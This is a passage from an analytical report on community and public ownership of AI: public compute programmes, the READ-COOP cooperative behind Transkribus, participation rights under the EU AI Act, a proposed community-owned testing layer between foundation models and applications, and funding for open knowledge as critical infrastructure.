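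A government could spend far more. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, cites estimates that Google's Transformer model cost about $900 to train in 2017 and its Gemini Ultra about $190 million in 2023. The Gemini Ultra figure is more than five times the operations centre's whole budget, but small compared with the cost of publicly funded projects such as the Apollo programme, which Furendal gives as a precedent. Even so, computers alone would not close the gap between a cooperative and a competing firm, because the cooperative would still need staff and customers. In the earlier example, ten times as much compute raised the cooperative's share of the combined value from 11 to only 20 per cent.

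NAIRR also serves researchers in the United States, so a speech team in Kampala cannot simply apply. An African programme could set different priorities, for example by reserving computing time for teams that have no computers of their own.

Companies that already dominate AI could capture public computing by winning much of the computing time. A research programme can limit this risk by restricting who can apply. NAIRR faces a greater risk from its suppliers, because its partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. Researchers get resources they might otherwise lack, but a team that builds its tools around one company's cloud may find it expensive to leave when the free credits run out. Established universities may also win more computing time than small colleges, because they have staff who know how to write applications. The number of projects does not show how the time was divided.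 Publishing each award and who supplied the computers would make supplier dependence and unequal allocation easier to detect.

### A cooperative that runs its own AI

Community ownership changes who receives the surplus, the money left after costs. Furendal describes several ways to share ownership of AI, including worker cooperatives, public funds that buy shares in AI companies, and nationalisation. He finds the case for shared ownership more compelling if private companies could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions. He considers the claim that people deserve payment for their data a weaker argument, since one person's data is worth almost nothing.

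READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Austria, already owns and runs an AI service, Transkribus, which turns pictures of historical documents into text. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, describe how Transkribus began with two research projects that received €10.6 million from the European Union. When the money ran out in 2019, the service could read handwriting with fewer than 5 per cent of characters wrong, but nobody was paying to keep it running, so the project's leaders turned it into a cooperative.

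Libraries, archives, universities and individuals become members of the cooperative by buying shares. Members can take part in decisions about the technology and how it is sold. The cooperative reinvests all its earnings in the service, so members get better software instead of dividends. Users' corrections also help train the models, with their consent. The later figures in the table come from Terras's *Cooperative AI in the Archive*.

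| | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 227 | 261 |
| Countries with members | 30 | 36 |
| Registered users | 235,000 | Over 400,000 |
| Images processed | 90 million | Over 110 million |

Supporters of open source have criticised READ-COOP for keeping its core software private. Terras and colleagues reply that publishing the underlying model could threaten the income that keeps the service going. Unlike a project that publishes everything under CC0, a cooperative can share ownership among its members while limiting what outsiders may copy.

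READ-COOP shows that community-owned AI can last for several years, but not that such cooperatives would work everywhere. Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that develops and hosts an AI platform for others to use. They acknowledge that READ-COOP may be an outlier, because it had large public grants, help from universities and an early lead in a specialised market. A Luo speech cooperative would find it harder to raise money from its users than a service for European archives does.

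*AI Commons* (Varon, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shortage of working systems. The researchers identified 234 organisations and projects in Africa, the Americas and Europe that might contribute to AI outside the control of large companies. Many had criticisms or plans, but few had built anything, and the researchers describe a "chasm" between imagining alternatives and developing them.

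The main risk for a cooperative is that insiders will run it for their own benefit. READ-COOP has one member for about every 1,500 registered users, so most of the people whose corrections could improve its models do not own it. Its first training data came from volunteers who transcribed the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's manuscripts for the Transcribe Bentham project. Their work did not make them owners, because membership requires buying a share. A cooperative could give regular contributors free membership or reserve board seats for them.

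Outsiders cannot easily judge how much say READ-COOP's ordinary members have. Seven of the nine people who wrote the 2025 account of the cooperative sit on its board, and one of the two peer reviewers did not approve the article. Terras and colleagues answered doubts about members' involvement by pointing to minutes and auditors' records, which they say show above-average attendance and voting. Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos also studied READ-COOP in *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and note that little research on cooperatives and AI exists so far.

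### The right to stop a project

A community might care more about being able to prevent a harmful product than about profits. European law does little to help it do so. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that providers should consult outsiders "when relevant" and that organisations using high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders". Maas and Moreno Inglés think this gives companies too much discretion.

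One proposal would have the law require an independent person or group, trained in involving the public, to join the design process. The independent party would suggest whom to invite and check that developers took the participants seriously. Developers would have to publish what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The law would not list which groups to invite, because even two hospitals in one country may work differently.

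Maas and Moreno Inglés also say that real control requires being able to refuse a system before anyone builds it. But in their legal proposal they do not explain what happens when participants contest a decision and the developer disagrees. The right would be binding only if the law let someone, such as a regulator or a court, suspend the project until the dispute is settled. The law would also have to specify who appoints and pays the independent party, since a reviewer whom the developer can replace has a reason to be lenient.

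The cost of independent review could also favour large companies. If a reviewer costs $50,000, a cooperative that earns $10,000 a year from a dictation app would have to spend five years' income, while a large company could easily afford it. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper about AI in public spaces, suggests adjusting spending on participation to the level of risk, and compares that spending with the cost of repairing the damage from a bad system. A low-risk app could then need only a short review, while software that allocates housing would need a full one.

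### A layer between the general model and each use

Even a legal right to take part may not help much with a general-purpose model, because it affects nearly everyone and nobody can list all its uses. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call this limit the "participatory ceiling". They reviewed how companies and researchers gather public input on such models and found that most efforts gave participants little power.

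In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model and suggest their own. It kept the principles with wide support and dropped the more divisive ones. Participants influenced the wording, but Anthropic decided how to use the votes, and they had no say in whether to release the model. The questions were also abstract. Suresh and colleagues point out that a teacher can say more about the risks of a tutoring program in a particular classroom than about whether an AI should value respect over clarity.

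One proposal divides AI into three layers, named after parts of a floor. The foundation is the general model. The surface is a particular use, such as a hospital's transcription tool. The "subfloor" between them is a set of shared data, tests and rules for one field. Charities, local governments, unions or community groups would own it.

One of their examples is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes:

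1. A company supplies a general speech recogniser. It may misunderstand some dialects or repeat stereotypes about patients.
2. Patients' organisations build the subfloor. One in a mostly Black community collects African American speech and asks midwives which mistakes would be dangerous in maternity care. Another collects speech from Asian immigrants and identifies risks in mental health care.
3. The organisations pool the recordings, use them to improve a shared recogniser and design tests for the risks they found.
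4. Patients and staff at each hospital decide whether they want the tool. If they do, they add local tests and a way for patients to opt out.

The example is hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed it with an expert in the field. Its main advantage is that hospitals would share work that each would otherwise repeat or skip. If a thorough set of tests cost $500,000, 100 hospitals could share one for $5,000 each. The same arrangement could suit African languages. Associations of Hausa speakers could own tests for medical advice in Hausa, and each clinic could decide whether to use a chatbot that passed them.

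Such a layer is hard to fund because any one hospital could save its $5,000 by waiting for the other 99 to pay. A health ministry could fund it from taxes, or the owners could charge hospitals for the test results. They could also charge the software companies, but would then depend on the businesses they were checking. Someone would also have to pay the patients' organisations, since Suresh and colleagues warn that participation can burden people who already have little time or money.

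Enforcement is harder still, because the proposal gives the middle layer no legal veto over the company that makes the general model. Suresh and colleagues hope that organisations representing much of an industry will be harder to ignore. That is plausible if hospitals agree to buy only tools that have passed the tests, or if a regulator makes passing them a condition of sale. Otherwise, a company could sell the tool to hospitals that care less about the tests. It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for a mistake. A small patients' organisation may hesitate to own a medical model if an injured patient could sue the organisation.

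Insiders could also dominate the layer. This danger is clearest in another of the paper's examples, software that detects fraudulent card payments. Customers would report payments that banks had wrongly refused, and working groups would turn the reports into guidance. But the proposed host is the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, and each firm's own lawyers and risk managers would apply the guidance. Customers might get better information and fewer refused payments, but they could not block any decision, whereas patients and staff in the medical example can reject the tool.

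### Open knowledge as critical infrastructure

Public money can also support the shared resources that AI companies use. In November 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation published a report calling on governments to recognise "open knowledge systems" as critical digital infrastructure. Open Knowledge Foundation's *A Call to Treat Open Knowledge as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) compares these systems to water and electricity supplies. Systems that qualify would get official protection and investment. The foundations argue that aggressive scraping by AI developers is draining the communities that maintain these systems.

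In *Knowledge as critical digital infrastructure*, Ávila and Toledo (2026) define this infrastructure to include the software, standards and data that public services depend on, as well as the information itself. They argue that if governments do not fund their own countries' archives and other collections, AI systems will have little information about those countries' languages and history.

Such resources are highly valuable. Open Future's *From Open Access to Collective Governance* (2025) cites estimates of $8.8 trillion for the world's open-source software and $28.9 billion for the images on Wikimedia Commons, a free media library. These sums help explain why governments might pay for maintenance, although nobody could collect them as income. Tarkowski and Valdelli warn that Wikimedia could become a "dark commons", which many AI systems use without people noticing and which has no influence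 over those systems. Official status would at least make the systems' dependence on Wikimedia visible.

However, companies could capture the benefits of this spending too. Suppose a government pays $1 million for a public collection of Luo speech, and a large company uses it for free. If the company would otherwise have paid for its own recordings, taxpayers have saved it up to $1 million. If it would otherwise have ignored Luo, the public money may have given Luo speakers a service they would otherwise lack. Local start-ups can use the collection in either case.

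Ávila and Toledo want companies that depend on open knowledge to contribute to its upkeep. Wikimedia Enterprise already collects such payments, but a project with a finished speech dataset could not easily copy that arrangement. Governments could instead tax AI companies' sales and give the money to open projects, without having to prove which data each company used. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $10 billion of sales would raise $10 million. But officials would have to decide which projects deserved the money, and Wikipedia could make its case more easily than a WhatsApp group of Hula speakers could.

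Ávila and Toledo also describe a proposal to make all publicly funded research and data open by default. This conflicts with Te Hiku's approach, since the station received public money but restricts access to its recordings. Ávila and Toledo recognise Indigenous peoples' right to manage their own cultural data, so they might accept an exception. Without one in the funding rules, a community that takes public money for its recordings could lose the right to refuse companies access, much as Common Voice's contributors did under CC0.
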